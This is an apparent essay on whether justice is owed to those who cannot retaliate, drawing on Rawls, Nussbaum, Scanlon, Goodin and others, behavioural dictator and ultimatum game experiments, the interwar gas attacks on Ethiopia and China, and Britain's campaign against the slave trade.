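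Another question is whom the provider would wrong by keeping everything. If he owes a share to the ten only because other members care about them, he seems to owe it to those members, just as the miner who votes for the pond because of a promise to his mother owes his vote to her. Van Schoelandt sets this question aside and asks only whether people without leverage receive the benefits of justice, but they could receive every benefit without having any moral standing.

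In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Moehler distinguishes two levels of morality. People who share moral ideals can live by them, and those ideals may include caring for the helpless. People without shared ideals need a minimal morality that each can accept out of self-interest. This plausibly describes how people who disagree deeply live together. But Van Schoelandt notes that, at the minimal level, Moehler's theory is sensitive to the bargaining positions of people who can produce different amounts. Someone who can neither produce nor threaten therefore depends on the shared ideals to protect her. The villagers would be safe if the miners' morality already included them, but otherwise they would be no better off than under Gauthier's theory.

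### Cooperation among free and equal people

Rawls held that bargaining strength should not determine what is just. He asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", in which they do not know their own talents or social advantages and so cannot use them to hold out for better terms. They begin from an equal division and allow inequalities in wealth only if these benefit the people who have least.

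Rawls's veil of ignorance resembles the insurance argument, since each person has to consider that she might be one of the less talented. But the providers in Vanderschraaf's game will in fact be inactive at times, whereas real people usually know a lot about their talents. A miner who knows that he will never be a villager can ask why he should reason as if he didn't know. Rawls's answer is a moral one, because he imposes the ignorance on the grounds that talents are irrelevant to what people deserve from one another.

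Yet Rawls also assumed that everyone in the society he described could cooperate fully throughout life, which appears to exclude many of the same people as the insurance argument. Stark defends him by arguing that people have claims to justice because they are persons, whether or not they can contribute, and that reciprocity applies only among people who can cooperate. Reciprocity here means that those who share in the benefits should also do their part. On this reading, Rawls's principles for dividing what people produce together cover only those who produce it, and what society owes to people who cannot contribute is a separate question of justice.

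Stark's reading keeps the contribution requirement but makes it much less harmful, because failing to meet it no longer puts anyone outside justice. It also fits the common belief that people who do their share have a special claim against those who could do theirs and won't. The philosopher Clark Wolf objects to letting Hume's conditions shape the original position at all. Those conditions leave people who need lifelong care without representation when others choose the principles, and he argues that their claim to care will then necessarily get a much lower priority. He would instead make their care a fundamental requirement of justice.

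## Views on which power to retaliate is irrelevant to what people are owed

### Rawls on force and cunning

Stark's defence of Rawls relies on Rawls's more basic conviction that bargaining strength should not settle what is just. Rawls argues for this from the purpose of principles of justice. People make conflicting claims, and they accept principles so that they can settle those claims without force or trickery. In a passage that Stark quotes, Rawls infers that the principles must rank claims by relevant facts about people, and that these do not include "their capacity to intimidate or coerce". A division by threat advantage ranks claims by that capacity, so it gives people roughly what they would have got without any principles.

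In Stark's example, Marty and Mary will receive $100 if they can agree how to divide it and nothing if they cannot. Marty is desperate for money and Mary hardly cares. She insists on $75, and he accepts $25 because it is better than nothing. Both gain from the agreement, but for Rawls that does not make it just, because nobody has shown that they started from a fair position. If neither had known which of them would be desperate, neither would have had a reason to favour the person who cared less.

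A contractarian can object that bargaining strength is a fair way to settle many questions. A surgeon can demand higher pay than a porter because fewer people could replace her, and hardly anyone thinks her pay unjust for that reason alone. Rawls can allow such bargains because his principles apply to the system of laws under which the surgeon and the hospital negotiate, and those laws already protect both from violence and fraud. He rules out letting threats determine that system.

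### Nussbaum on who gets into the original position

Yet Rawls also adopted Hume's view that questions of justice arise between people of roughly equal powers. According to Nussbaum (2005), the point of this condition is that nobody should be able to dominate the others. Stark observes that the condition has no effect in Rawls's theory. People in the original position don't know whether they are strong, so they can't refuse terms for that reason, as the strong do in an ordinary bargain. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls no longer mentioned equal ability and relied instead on his assumption of lifelong cooperation.

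The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that the condition still does harm. In *Beyond the Social Contract* (2003), lectures from the project that became her book *Frontiers of Justice*, she says the condition settles who takes part before the demand for impartiality takes effect. Rawls hides people's wealth and talents from them but lets them know they have no serious disability. They then choose fair principles for one another.

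Nussbaum gives the example of Sesha, Eva Kittay's daughter. Sesha loves music and hugs her parents, but she will never walk, talk or read, and others have to wash, dress and feed her. Nobody in Rawls's original position has to consider that she might turn out to be Sesha. The people there design society's basic institutions without considering Sesha's needs, which are left until later. Nussbaum objects that they could choose principles for other people as well as for themselves.

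Nussbaum also thinks a theory designed for independent adults misdescribes adults themselves. She cites a 1998 estimate by the US Department of Labor that nearly one in four American households was caring at home for a relative or friend over fifty. Vanderschraaf used similar facts to give selfish people a reason to insure themselves, but Nussbaum uses them to argue that most people are independent for only part of their lives, so a theory of justice should begin with people who have bodies and need care. On her capabilities approach, a just society secures for each person the real opportunities a dignified human life requires. Sesha's claim to these opportunities rests on her dignity as a needy and sociable being, and she doesn't have to offer anything in return.

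Rawls admitted that his theory might fail on disability and on the treatment of animals. He wrote that either these were not questions of political justice or his theory was wrong about them. His defenders say that Nussbaum overstates the failure. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, reports Samuel Freeman's reply that Rawls thought a capacity for a sense of justice was sufficient for being owed justice, but never said it was necessary. Rawls also never required the ability to retaliate or to benefit anyone. This answer works well for people who are merely weak, like the villagers, who can understand and act on principles as well as the miners can, but it leaves open whether Sesha is owed justice.

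### Impartiality and reciprocity

The political theorist Brian Barry thought that Rawls and Hume had each combined two incompatible theories of justice. One is justice as mutual advantage. The other, which Barry called justice as impartiality, requires people to choose principles from a standpoint where bargaining advantages have no influence.

According to Lister, Barry's main argument against mutual advantage is that a much stronger side can dominate the other instead of cooperating with it. If justice required only mutual advantage, a tribute arrangement like the one the raiders offered the farmers would be just, because both sides gain from it. Barry concluded that justice must consist in something else.

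The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that Barry had overlooked a motive between self-interest and impartiality. People may be committed on principle to treating well those who treat them well. Someone with this commitment returns a favour even to a person who could never punish him for failing to do so. That would protect weak people who have something to give. Barry answered that reciprocity still leaves out those who have nothing to give.

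Lister thinks that whether people who can't reciprocate are owed a fair share depends on what reciprocity requires. Someone who could do his share but refuses treats the others as less than his equals, but someone who is unable to do it shows no disrespect. Duties of fair sharing can therefore depend on the willingness of those who are able to reciprocate, and still extend to those who aren't.

Lister holds that some duties do not depend on reciprocity. It would be wrong to torture a captured torturer for a small gain, and a bystander who could easily save a drowning man must do so even if the man would not have saved him. Fair sharing differs because its purpose is to establish a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals, and one side cannot do this alone. *Justice as Fairness and Reciprocity* applies this idea internationally, defending an unconditional duty to help establish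 just global institutions but no duty to share fairly on one's own before they exist.

On this view, the miners must not starve the villagers by poisoning their river, whatever the villagers would have done in their place. They need not share the mine's profits with the villagers until the two groups have common institutions. A gunboat would not change either conclusion. The miners also have a duty to help build common institutions, so they could not escape the duty to share by blocking those institutions.

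### Who decides what counts as a contribution

In a 1990 article, partly reprinted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan drew a broader contrast than Barry's. He called people's abilities to harm and to contribute strategic capacities, because people can use them to influence others who are purely self-interested. Under what he called justice as reciprocity, people have rights only because of these capacities. Subject-centred justice bases rights on a person's needs or non-strategic capacities. Nussbaum's theory and utilitarianism are both subject-centred. Buchanan also classed Rawls's theory as subject-centred, and said that Rawls had confirmed this in conversation.

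Buchanan pointed out that if all moral rights depend on being able to contribute, testing bullets on people who can't contribute violates nobody's rights. Gauthier had already accepted conclusions nearly as harsh, so this was unlikely to persuade him. Buchanan's other argument, which does not rely on the reader's horror, is that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how other people have organised society. A man with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be a competent hunter or a full member of a peasant village, but a society that conducts its business through written contracts may class him as incompetent.

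Suppose a hundred people can all work in a simple economy, each producing 10 units. Ninety of them could produce 15 each in a more complex economy, but the other ten could not work in it. If the ninety adopt it, they turn ten contributors into dependants. Justice as reciprocity, the view that people owe things only to contributors, applies only after this choice, so it cannot be used to judge whether the choice was fair. Buchanan therefore considers it incomplete as well as harsh.

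A bargaining theorist can answer that the ninety would do better without the ten, so the ninety have no reason to stay in the simple economy. But this only repeats that the ten lack leverage. The ten were doing their full share until the others changed what counted as a share, and it is hard to believe that they have no complaint.

In *The Racial Contract* (1997), Mills made a related argument about agreements that powerful people actually made. White people were the parties to the contract he described, and nonwhite people were its objects. Much of the benefit came from nonwhite people's land and labour, rather than from what white people created among themselves.

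Suppose two empires would each like to plunder a third people, but each holds back for fear of the other. They agree on a border through the third people's territory, and each then takes 50 a year. By the empires' own reckoning, their agreement has produced a cooperative surplus of 100, though all of it is stolen. Gauthier's proviso would not forbid this unless the empires wanted the third people as partners. Under a theory on which only the parties' benefit matters, this agreement is no different from one to build a bridge.

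Mills's argument also undermines the idea that leverage is a natural fact that morality has to accept. The people in his account were often weak because others had conquered, disarmed or enslaved them. If they were owed little because they had little power, the wrongdoers would benefit from both the conquest and the weakness it caused. Without rejecting the ideal of an agreement between equals, Mills objected that philosophers had written as if it described their societies, when the actual agreement had restricted equality to white people.

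### Scanlon on objections that nobody has to fear

A villager does not need the power to retaliate to pass Scanlon's test, because Scanlon compares her burden with each miner's individually. Utilitarians instead add burdens together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and this can change the answer.

Suppose 2,000 miners would each lose 10 by paying for the settling pond, and 100 villagers would each lose 150 without it. A utilitarian who took these figures as measures of well-being would compare total losses of 20,000 and 15,000, and let the town dump its waste. Scanlon would compare the individual losses of 10 and 150, and require the pond. Neither gives any weight to the villagers' power to retaliate. The utilitarian counts their losses in full and decides against them only because there are few of them.

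People can also object to a principle for reasons other than its effect on their welfare. If a principle assigns a burden by race, a person who bears it can reject the principle, even though a lottery would have imposed the same burden on somebody else. Her objection is that the principle treats her race as a reason to burden her. A villager could object similarly to a rule that let towns pollute only the rivers of people who cannot retaliate. Besides leaving her hungry, the rule would treat her weakness as a reason to do so.

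It is harder to see what Scanlon's test offers someone like Sesha. On his theory, the ability to assess reasons is distinctive of human life, and people respect one another by acting on principles that each could accept. Someone else could object on Sesha's behalf, but the theory would then need to explain why those objections count if she can't assess reasons herself.

Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, suggests that contractualists should require only the capacity to share goals with others, which many children and disabled people have. A small child who helps lay the table shares a goal with her father, although she could not negotiate a contract. This requirement would include many more people, but Cook bases the resulting duties on relationships of sharing, and the miners have no such relationship with the villagers. If actual sharing is necessary,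 his proposal helps dependants within a community more than strangers outside it.

### Authority without power

A villager who can't retaliate may be right to object to the pollution and still have no way of stopping it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's review of Scanlon's essays, *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, helps explain why her objection matters anyway. Darwall stresses that in Scanlon's theory, harm to someone's interests counts because it gives *that person* grounds to reject a principle, and not just as a bad result to add to a total.

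Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) begins with a man standing on a woman's foot. She could get him to move by making him sympathise with her pain. She could also demand that he move, which would assume that she has the authority to demand it and that he must answer to her if he ignores her. This authority is different from the power to make him move. A lender too frail to collect a debt still has the authority to demand repayment, whereas a robber has no authority over his victim even if his knife gives him power.

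Darwall holds that to resent an injury is already to hold someone answerable for it, and that a person can be answerable to someone who cannot punish him. He therefore thinks Hume was wrong to focus on whether the creatures he imagined could make anyone feel their resentment.

Accepting someone's authority changes what people do even if nobody can enforce it, though a sceptic may suspect that such authority is only a word. A borrower who accepts the frail lender's authority will explain himself if he is late, and knows he can't clear the debt by giving the same amount to a beggar. If he felt only pity, he could give the money to whichever of them needed it more. Accepting the villagers' authority would likewise give them the say over their river, which Hume's duties of humanity did not.

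### Goodin's reversal

For Hobbes, Hume and Gauthier, people have less reason to restrain themselves towards others who are much weaker. Robert Goodin argued instead, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), that people have a special responsibility to protect those whose interests are most vulnerable to their actions. On this view, if the village gets all its food from the river and a city further downstream gets only a hundredth of its food there, the miners have a greater responsibility to the village, even though the city is far more able to hurt them.

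According to Panitch and Horne, in *Vulnerability, Health Care, and Need*, Goodin thinks that people must not exploit those who depend on them and must also help prevent others from doing so. Because desperate people are the easiest to exploit, this requires meeting their basic needs. He wanted the state to do this under fixed rules, because private donors can refuse help as they please, which leaves the people who rely on them even more dependent. His proposal therefore addresses the situation in which Hume's duties of humanity are weakest, when a weak person's treatment depends on a strong person's continued sympathy.

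Panitch and Horne object that vulnerability does not itself explain the duty. To be vulnerable is to be at risk of some harm, and that harm gives others a reason to act. They call vulnerability a "mere middle-man" between the duty and the needs and harms that justify it.

The example of a tavern keeper in the mining town shows why this is plausible. He would be ruined if the miners gave up drinking, so he depends on their choices as heavily as the villagers do. But the miners don't owe it to him to keep drinking, because by stopping they would only be taking their own money elsewhere, whereas they would be poisoning the villagers' water. Dependence is therefore not enough to create a duty, and the size of a duty does not simply increase with the degree of dependence.

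Goodin's idea is more useful for deciding *who* has a duty. Many people could feed the villagers, but only the miners can stop the pollution. Panitch and Horne criticise vulnerability as a basis for the welfare state, but accept that it helps to explain what people owe those who depend on them directly. That is enough to make the town responsible for the river. It also shows that someone's power can affect what she owes without affecting what others owe her, since the town's power over the river adds to its duties but the villagers' lack of power does not reduce what the town owes them.

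### Whether these views assume the equality they need

A contractarian can reply that all these philosophers assume the equality they arrive at. Rawls makes people ignorant of their strength because he already thinks strength is irrelevant, and Scanlon counts everyone's objections because he already thinks they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that contractualism rests on the equal moral status of persons, and that contractualists do not claim to demonstrate what is reasonable from outside morality. If a miner sees no reason to care about a villager's objections, Scanlon's test will not give him one.

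This is true, but the criticism is weaker than it sounds. Hume also made an assumption when he kept his creatures out of justice by leaving them out of the public whose benefit counted. Gauthier assumed less about morality, but he did assume that people have reason to pursue their own aims. A man of twenty-five might not care at all what happens to him after sixty. If he still has a reason to save for his old age, people can have reasons that do not depend on what they now care about, and the villagers' hunger might give the miners such a reason. If he has no reason to save, some people will also have no reason to keep a bargain that benefits them only later. The contractarian then has to accept that his theory excludes people who care little about their own future, as he accepts that it excludes people with nothing to offer.

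There is also a case for the assumption of equality. Anyone who thinks that losing a gunboat changes what others may do to the villagers should explain why. The fact that the villagers can no longer stop the miners explains why the miners could get away with more, but not why more would be permissible, unless one already believes that people owe others only what those others can force from them.

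### Must a moral reason move someone who does not care?

Contractarians also object that a theory like Scanlon's may not motivate people to comply with it. Carlsmith's Big would burn Little alive for one extra day of happiness and feel nothing. Gauthier's theory at least tries to base morality on the interests of people like Big. Scanlon can tell Big that he is acting on a principle Little could reasonably reject, but Big can agree and still burn Little.

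Scanlon's followers answer that most people, unlike Big, want to be able to justify themselves to others. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, finds this a plausible explanation of why people care about morality so deeply. Nussbaum likewise argues that people aim at justice for its own sake, and cites as evidence that societies have recently included disabled people more fully. But disabled people and their families also campaigned for this, so pressure may have caused some of the change. And even if Nussbaum is right about most people, Big is still indifferent.

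The dispute is therefore about whether a moral reason must be able to motivate the person it applies to, even if he lacks sympathy. A strict contractarian thinks it must. On this view, if Big could think clearly about all the facts and still find nothing that moved him to spare Little, he has no reason to spare him, and therefore no duty to.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of the first step in *Internal and External Reasons*. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if he could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from what he already cares about. Otherwise, it is unclear what telling him that he has a reason does, apart from putting pressure on him. Williams did not take the second step. He thought that one could still call such a man cruel.

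Philippa Foot rejected the second step in 1972 by comparing morality to etiquette. A rule of etiquette applies to a man who thinks etiquette is silly, even if it gives him no reason to obey. Morality might apply to Big in the same way. If so, he would wrong Little by burning him, even though he had no reason not to. This view protects Little's standing without doubtful claims about Big's psychology, but many people find it uncomfortable because they expect morality to have more authority over Big than etiquette does.

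Scanlon rejects the first step. He thinks that Little's suffering is a reason for Big to stop, and that Big's failure to respond to it is a fault in Big. Kantians go further and argue that Big is irrational, because he values his own ability to choose and pursue his ends and cannot consistently deny the value of the same ability in Little. If this argument worked, it would show that Big is wrong by his own standards. But Big may value his ability only because it is his, which is not obviously inconsistent.

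None of these replies would save Little, but they show that the contractarian needs more than the fact that Big is unmoved. He needs both steps, and the second has very odd results when other people's sympathies differ. A miner with a sister in the village would have a duty to vote for the pond, while his callous neighbour would have none. People usually think callousness makes someone worse, not that it releases him from his obligations. Among people who cooperate, Gauthier avoided this result by basing their duties on interests they all share, but he had no such interest to appeal to in the case of people who have nothing to offer.

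Even if Big had a self-interested reason to spare Little, it might be the wrong kind of reason. If Little were dangerous, Big would have the same reason to leave him alone as the hiker has to avoid the bear, and this would not explain how burning Little *wrongs* him. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that moral philosophers make a mistake when they cite the benefits of doing one's duty to prove that people should do it. Reid had objected to Hume on similar grounds, arguing that a debtor should repay because he owes the money.

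A contractarian can answer that Prichard has refused to explain morality, and that an explanation in terms of interests is better than none. But the villagers, like the strong, can ask why they should comply with a rule under which they starve. The strict contractarian can give them no reason to, so he has to say that they need not. On his view the miners have no duty to the villagers, but if the villagers ever got their gunboat and sank the town's ore barges without warning, the miners would have no right to complain, because they had never given the villagers any terms to break.

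## How people and states treat those who cannot hit back

The descriptive claim is that people restrain themselves only towards those who can retaliate. If it is true, the miners will not build the settling pond, whatever they owe the villagers. A single counterexample would refute that claim. It is harder to refute the weaker claim that most of the decent treatment outsiders receive would disappear if they had no leverage. Experiments can measure how much remains without leverage when a few dollars are at stake. For larger stakes, the evidence has to come from history, where nobody can remove one side's leverage and keep everything else the same.

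### Giving with and without the power to refuse

Proposers in the ultimatum game usually offer far more than the smallest possible amount. If they did so only out of fairness, they would offer just as much when the recipient could not refuse. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) tested this in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* by having people divide $5 or $10 in the ultimatum game and in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. When the money was real, dictators gave significantly less than ultimatum proposers offered, so fairness could not be the whole explanation. But more than half of the dictators still gave something. Doubling the sum did not change these results.

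Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003) ran the ultimatum and dictator games with children and teenagers aged seven to eighteen. They found that even the young children offered much less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer.

Later researchers pooled many such experiments. Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues (2004) found that ultimatum proposers offered 40 per cent of the money on average. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, found that dictators gave away an average of 28.3 per cent. Judging by these averages, people give about seven tenths as much when the recipient cannot refuse. This estimate is rough because the two sets of experiments had different participants and rules.

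Individuals also differ widely around the average. Of Engel's dictators, 36 per cent kept everything. The other 64 per cent therefore gave about 44 per cent of the money on average, slightly more than the average ultimatum offer. Leverage may therefore matter a great deal to how some people treat a stranger and little to how others do.

How much dictators give also depends on who is watching and what they know about the recipient. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues found in the 1990s that giving fell by about half when not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy found that dictators who learned the recipient's surname gave 27 per cent instead of 18, while surnames had no effect on offers in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse. Thinking of the recipient as a particular person apparently increases giving only when the recipient cannot refuse.

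### Taking from people who cannot stop it

In 2007 the economist John List made the dictator game more like the river case by adding an option to take money. In his ordinary version, about 70 per cent of dictators gave the recipient some of an extra $5. When dictators could also take up to $5 that the recipient already had, only 10 per cent gave anything, and the average dictator took about half of the recipient's money. Engel had concluded that the option to take made no significant difference across experiments, but Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann re-analysed his data in 2014 and found that it clearly reduced giving. Engel's other results held up.

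This is bad for the village, though it is hard to say how bad. The dictators in List's experiment could have taken everything, but on average they left half. They may also have seen the option to take as an invitation, since the experimenter offered it.

A field experiment gave a more encouraging result. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) had assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at the reception desks of banks, hotels and other institutions in 40 countries. Each wallet contained the owner's contact details, but the owner had no way to find out who had it. Staff contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets with no money and 51 per cent of those with the equivalent of about $13. In the three countries where the researchers also tried about $94, the figure rose to 72 per cent, whereas purely selfish people would be less likely to return a wallet with more money in it.

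List's dictators knew they were playing a game in which the money could end up with either player, whereas a receptionist who pockets someone's wallet can hardly avoid seeing it as theft. If that explains the difference, the villagers' prospects depend on whether the miners think the river belongs to the village. People who can't retaliate also have little influence over what others think belongs to them.

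A meta-analysis by Andrea Larney and colleagues (2019) found that people in dictator games tend to give away a smaller share as the stakes rise, while offers in ultimatum games hardly change. The pond might cost a miner weeks of wages.

### When a little power is worse than none

The standard games compare recipients who can destroy the whole surplus with recipients who can do nothing. Most real outsiders are somewhere in between. A group of Dutch psychologists studied these intermediate cases, first asking whether proposers want to be fair or only to appear fair.

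Suppose a proposer divides 30 chips, each worth 2 to him and 1 to the recipient. To split the money equally, he must give her 20 chips. If she doesn't know that his chips are worth more, an offer of 15 looks fair to her, but it earns him 30 and her only 15. Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt (2000) used this kind of asymmetry in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject the offer, and in the dictator game, where she can't. Ultimatum proposers took advantage of recipients who didn't know the chips' value, but dictators made little use of that ignorance. They concluded that recipients sometimes do better when they have no power, because a proposer who can't be refused thinks about what would be right instead of what he can get the recipient to accept.

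*Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness* (van Dijk, de Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004) reports two further experiments in which the people who used fairness strategically were mainly "proselfs", who generally put their own outcomes first. People who care more about both sides' outcomes did so less.

Michel Handgraaf and colleagues then varied the recipient's power by degrees in *Less power or powerless* (2008). They used a type of ultimatum game that Ramzi Suleiman had introduced in 1996, in which a rejection multiplies both players' proposed shares by some fraction. A fraction of 0 gives the ordinary ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. At 0.9, a rejection costs each player only a tenth of their proposed share. At 1, it costs them nothing, so the proposer alone decides the split, as in a dictator game.

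Suppose a selfish proposer has 10 units and believes that the recipient will reject any offer below 4. If he offers 4, he keeps 6. If he offers nothing and she rejects, he keeps only the fraction of his 10 units that survives a rejection. He therefore offers 4 while that fraction is below 0.6 and nothing once it is above 0.6. Other beliefs about the recipient would move the threshold, but he would never become *more* generous as her power to punish him shrank.

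Offers fell as power shifted towards the proposer, but rose again when the recipient became completely powerless. A recipient who could do slight damage therefore fared worse than one who could do none. Handgraaf and colleagues argue that offers rose because proposers felt responsible for a powerless recipient, whereas they saw a recipient with some power as an opponent in a negotiation.

Recipients did not expect this. They preferred more power to less, and especially wanted to avoid having none. The villagers would presumably want to be able to block the mine road for an hour, even if this only led the miners to treat the pond as a matter for bargaining.

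The finding contradicts the idea that people always treat others better when those others have more leverage. The evidence that responsibility explains the rise in offers is correlational: proposers who felt more responsible offered more, but this could also happen if generous people both feel responsible and make good offers. The recipient was also a harmless stranger with a claim to half of a sum that nobody had earned, so the finding gives no reason to expect the same response from someone who would have to give up his income.

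Evidence also suggests that power reduces sympathy. *Power, distress, and compassion* (2008) reports a study in which pairs of people told each other face to face about experiences that had made them suffer. Listeners with a greater sense of their own power felt less distress and less compassion. They recognised the speaker's emotions as well as other listeners did, but seemed less interested in forming a relationship. The study measured how powerful people felt in general, not whether they controlled what happened to the speaker, so it doesn't contradict Handgraaf's result. But it suggests that Hume's duties of humanity will often depend on people whose sympathies are weaker than average.

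### Being strong and being dangerous

Aaron Sell, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (2009) proposed that anger is a bargaining tactic. An angry person threatens to harm others or withhold benefits until they give more weight to his welfare. If the theory is right, people who can do more harm or withhold more benefits should get angry more easily and expect better treatment.

Sell and colleagues compared people's physical strength and attractiveness with their answers to questions about anger, conflict and entitlement. Stronger men were more prone to anger, reported winning more conflicts and felt entitled to better treatment. Attractiveness mattered more for women. Stronger men were also more likely to think that force works, even between countries. A man's strength has no bearing on whether his country can win a war, so they took this as a sign that the underlying psychology evolved in small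 groups, where one man's strength would have affected who won.

The participants were mostly students, and the results are correlations. Michael Bang Petersen and Lasse Laustsen (2019) later studied a related attitude and found, across twelve samples, that physically stronger men tended to be more accepting of inequality between groups. That supports a link between strength and what men think they are due, though it isn't a replication of the original study.

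Jared Piazza, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2014) studied what people think they owe others, rather than what people feel entitled to, by asking about the moral standing of animals. Earlier research had concentrated on how intelligent people think an animal is and whether they think it can suffer. Across four studies, Piazza and colleagues found that harmfulness mattered at least as much. People granted less standing to animals they considered harmful, even after the researchers took suffering and intelligence into account.

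The third study separated an animal's disposition to do harm from its ability to do so, and only the disposition lowered its moral standing. In the fourth, this effect mainly reflected concern about harm to humans. An animal that would do harm if it could therefore gets no more sympathy for being unable to, and it also has no power to retaliate.

These results are more compatible than they first seem. A strong man may get respect from people who don't believe they owe it to him, just as a hiker backs away from a bear. A gunboat might get the villagers their pond but also convince the miners that the villagers are dangerous, with effects that would outlast the gunboat. Piazza and colleagues did not test whether people treat human outsiders as they treat animals in this respect. If people do, the best reputation for a weak group is that it can defend itself but doesn't want to attack.

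### Poison gas

In December 1935, two months after invading Ethiopia, Italy began dropping mustard gas from aircraft. The gas burned people's skin and lungs, and it contaminated water and pasture. Ethiopia had no chemical weapons, almost no air force and very few gas masks. Both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League of Nations in June 1936, but the following month the League lifted the limited sanctions it had placed on Italy.

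Japan used gas in China from 1937, again against an enemy that could not respond with gas. In the Second World War, the main European armies did not use gas on one another's soldiers as they had in the First, although all of them had stockpiles and Britain had issued masks to nearly its whole population.

Deterrence is the obvious explanation. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union could each expect gas in return, while Ethiopia and China could not threaten to retaliate in kind. A state could also protect an ally by threatening to retaliate on its behalf. In May 1942, Winston Churchill announced that Britain would treat a German gas attack on Soviet forces as an attack on itself, and the next month Franklin Roosevelt warned Japan that the United States would retaliate for gas attacks in China. By then Japan had been using gas there for years, and China gained this protection only after the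 United States had joined the war for other reasons.

The political scientist Richard Price argued, in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995) and a later book, that fear of retaliation does not fully explain why Britain and Germany refrained from using gas. Each could also retaliate for the bombing of its cities, and both bombed cities anyway. Price attributed the difference to a taboo. Governments and officers had come to regard gas as illegitimate, so armies neglected to prepare for it and leaders expected that using it would be an especially grave step. In his view, deterrence worked partly because the taboo had already set gas apart from other weapons.

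Price also uses the taboo to explain the use of gas in Ethiopia. States had presented the ban on gas as a standard of conduct among "civilised" nations. The first ban, at The Hague in 1899, bound its signatories only in wars with one another, and several states joined the Geneva Protocol on condition that it would not bind them against enemies who broke it or had not joined. People who thought of Africans as uncivilised found it easier to tolerate gas attacks on them.

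Epicurus also left peoples outside the compact unprotected, but Ethiopia had joined the ban and suffered the attacks anyway. Even if Price is right, the norm did little to protect people whom the strong did not already count as equals.

The Ethiopian case can't settle the dispute between the two readings, because the Ethiopians were unable to retaliate and many Europeans also considered them uncivilised. The war in the Pacific is more useful. By early 1945, Japan had little ability to retaliate against American forces, and thousands of Americans were dying in attacks on Japanese soldiers dug into caves and tunnels on Iwo Jima, where gas would have been very effective. American propaganda was also openly racist towards the Japanese. Yet the United States kept to Roosevelt's policy of not using gas first. Price and Nina Tannenwald cite this as evidence that the norm itself restrained states.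 A defender of deterrence can reply that Germany was still fighting until May and that Japan could have taken revenge on the Chinese, but neither point seems strong enough to explain all of the restraint.

In March 1945, though, American bombers burned down much of Tokyo and killed tens of thousands of people in a night, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs. The norm against gas that had protected Japanese soldiers did not protect Japanese civilians from these attacks. Germany's restraint was narrower still. Its government withheld gas from the battlefield but murdered millions of Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers. These victims could not retaliate, and the Allies' threats to answer gas with gas did not cover them.

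Deterrence therefore explains much about who was attacked with gas. Norms help explain why governments treated gas in particular as off limits, sometimes even when using it would have been safe for the attacker. Neither implies that governments were generally willing to spare people who could not hurt them.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Britain's sixty-year campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best candidate for the opposite case. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral action in modern history. Their definition requires a policy to have an explicit moral justification, leave the country's own citizens materially worse off on balance, and impose some of the cost on its strongest supporters. Many or most citizens must also know that they bear a cost.

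Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic, and by 1805 British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Britain then worked until 1867 to persuade, bribe or force other countries to give it up. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly of disease. Britain's share of world sugar production fell to 15 per cent by 1850, while its competitors went on importing enslaved workers.

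Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year, averaged over the sixty years:

| Source of loss | Per cent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation paid to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The slave trade itself and its supplies | 0.55 |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
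| Carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95. The total of 1.78 is right if it excludes exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the supplies to slave traders. With either total, naval patrols and diplomacy were a tiny part of the cost. Most of it was income that Britain lost by giving up the trade and letting its sugar colonies decline. The pond would be a similar expense for the mining town, which would be paying to stop profiting from harm to others.

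People often confuse the two kinds of cost. The historian Alan Lester quotes a campaigner for a naval memorial who claimed that the West Africa Squadron alone took 2 per cent of GDP and half of the naval budget at its height. Kaufmann and Pape's figure for all suppression costs is one fortieth of that GDP share, though their figure is an average and the 1840s were more expensive than most decades. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols used a little over 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak. By comparison, Kaufmann and Pape report that wealthy countries gave an average of 0.23 per cent of national product in development aid without commercial strings between 1975 and 1996.

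### Rival explanations of the campaign

Enslaved people had very little leverage over Britain, so Britain's campaign against slavery looks like a clear counterexample to the claim that moral concern for outsiders depends in practice on their capacity to retaliate. However, several historians have argued that self-interest played a larger part in the campaign than this suggests.

Eric Williams argued in 1944 that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and that abolition served British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape say that scholars now regard this thesis as discredited, and production in the islands reached a record in 1805, which counts against a decline. They also reject the idea that Britain suppressed other countries' slave trade to stop rivals from profiting from its sacrifice. By the late 1830s the only large importers of slaves left were Cuba and Brazil, which hardly threatened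 Britain, and cutting off their supply made sugar more expensive for British consumers.

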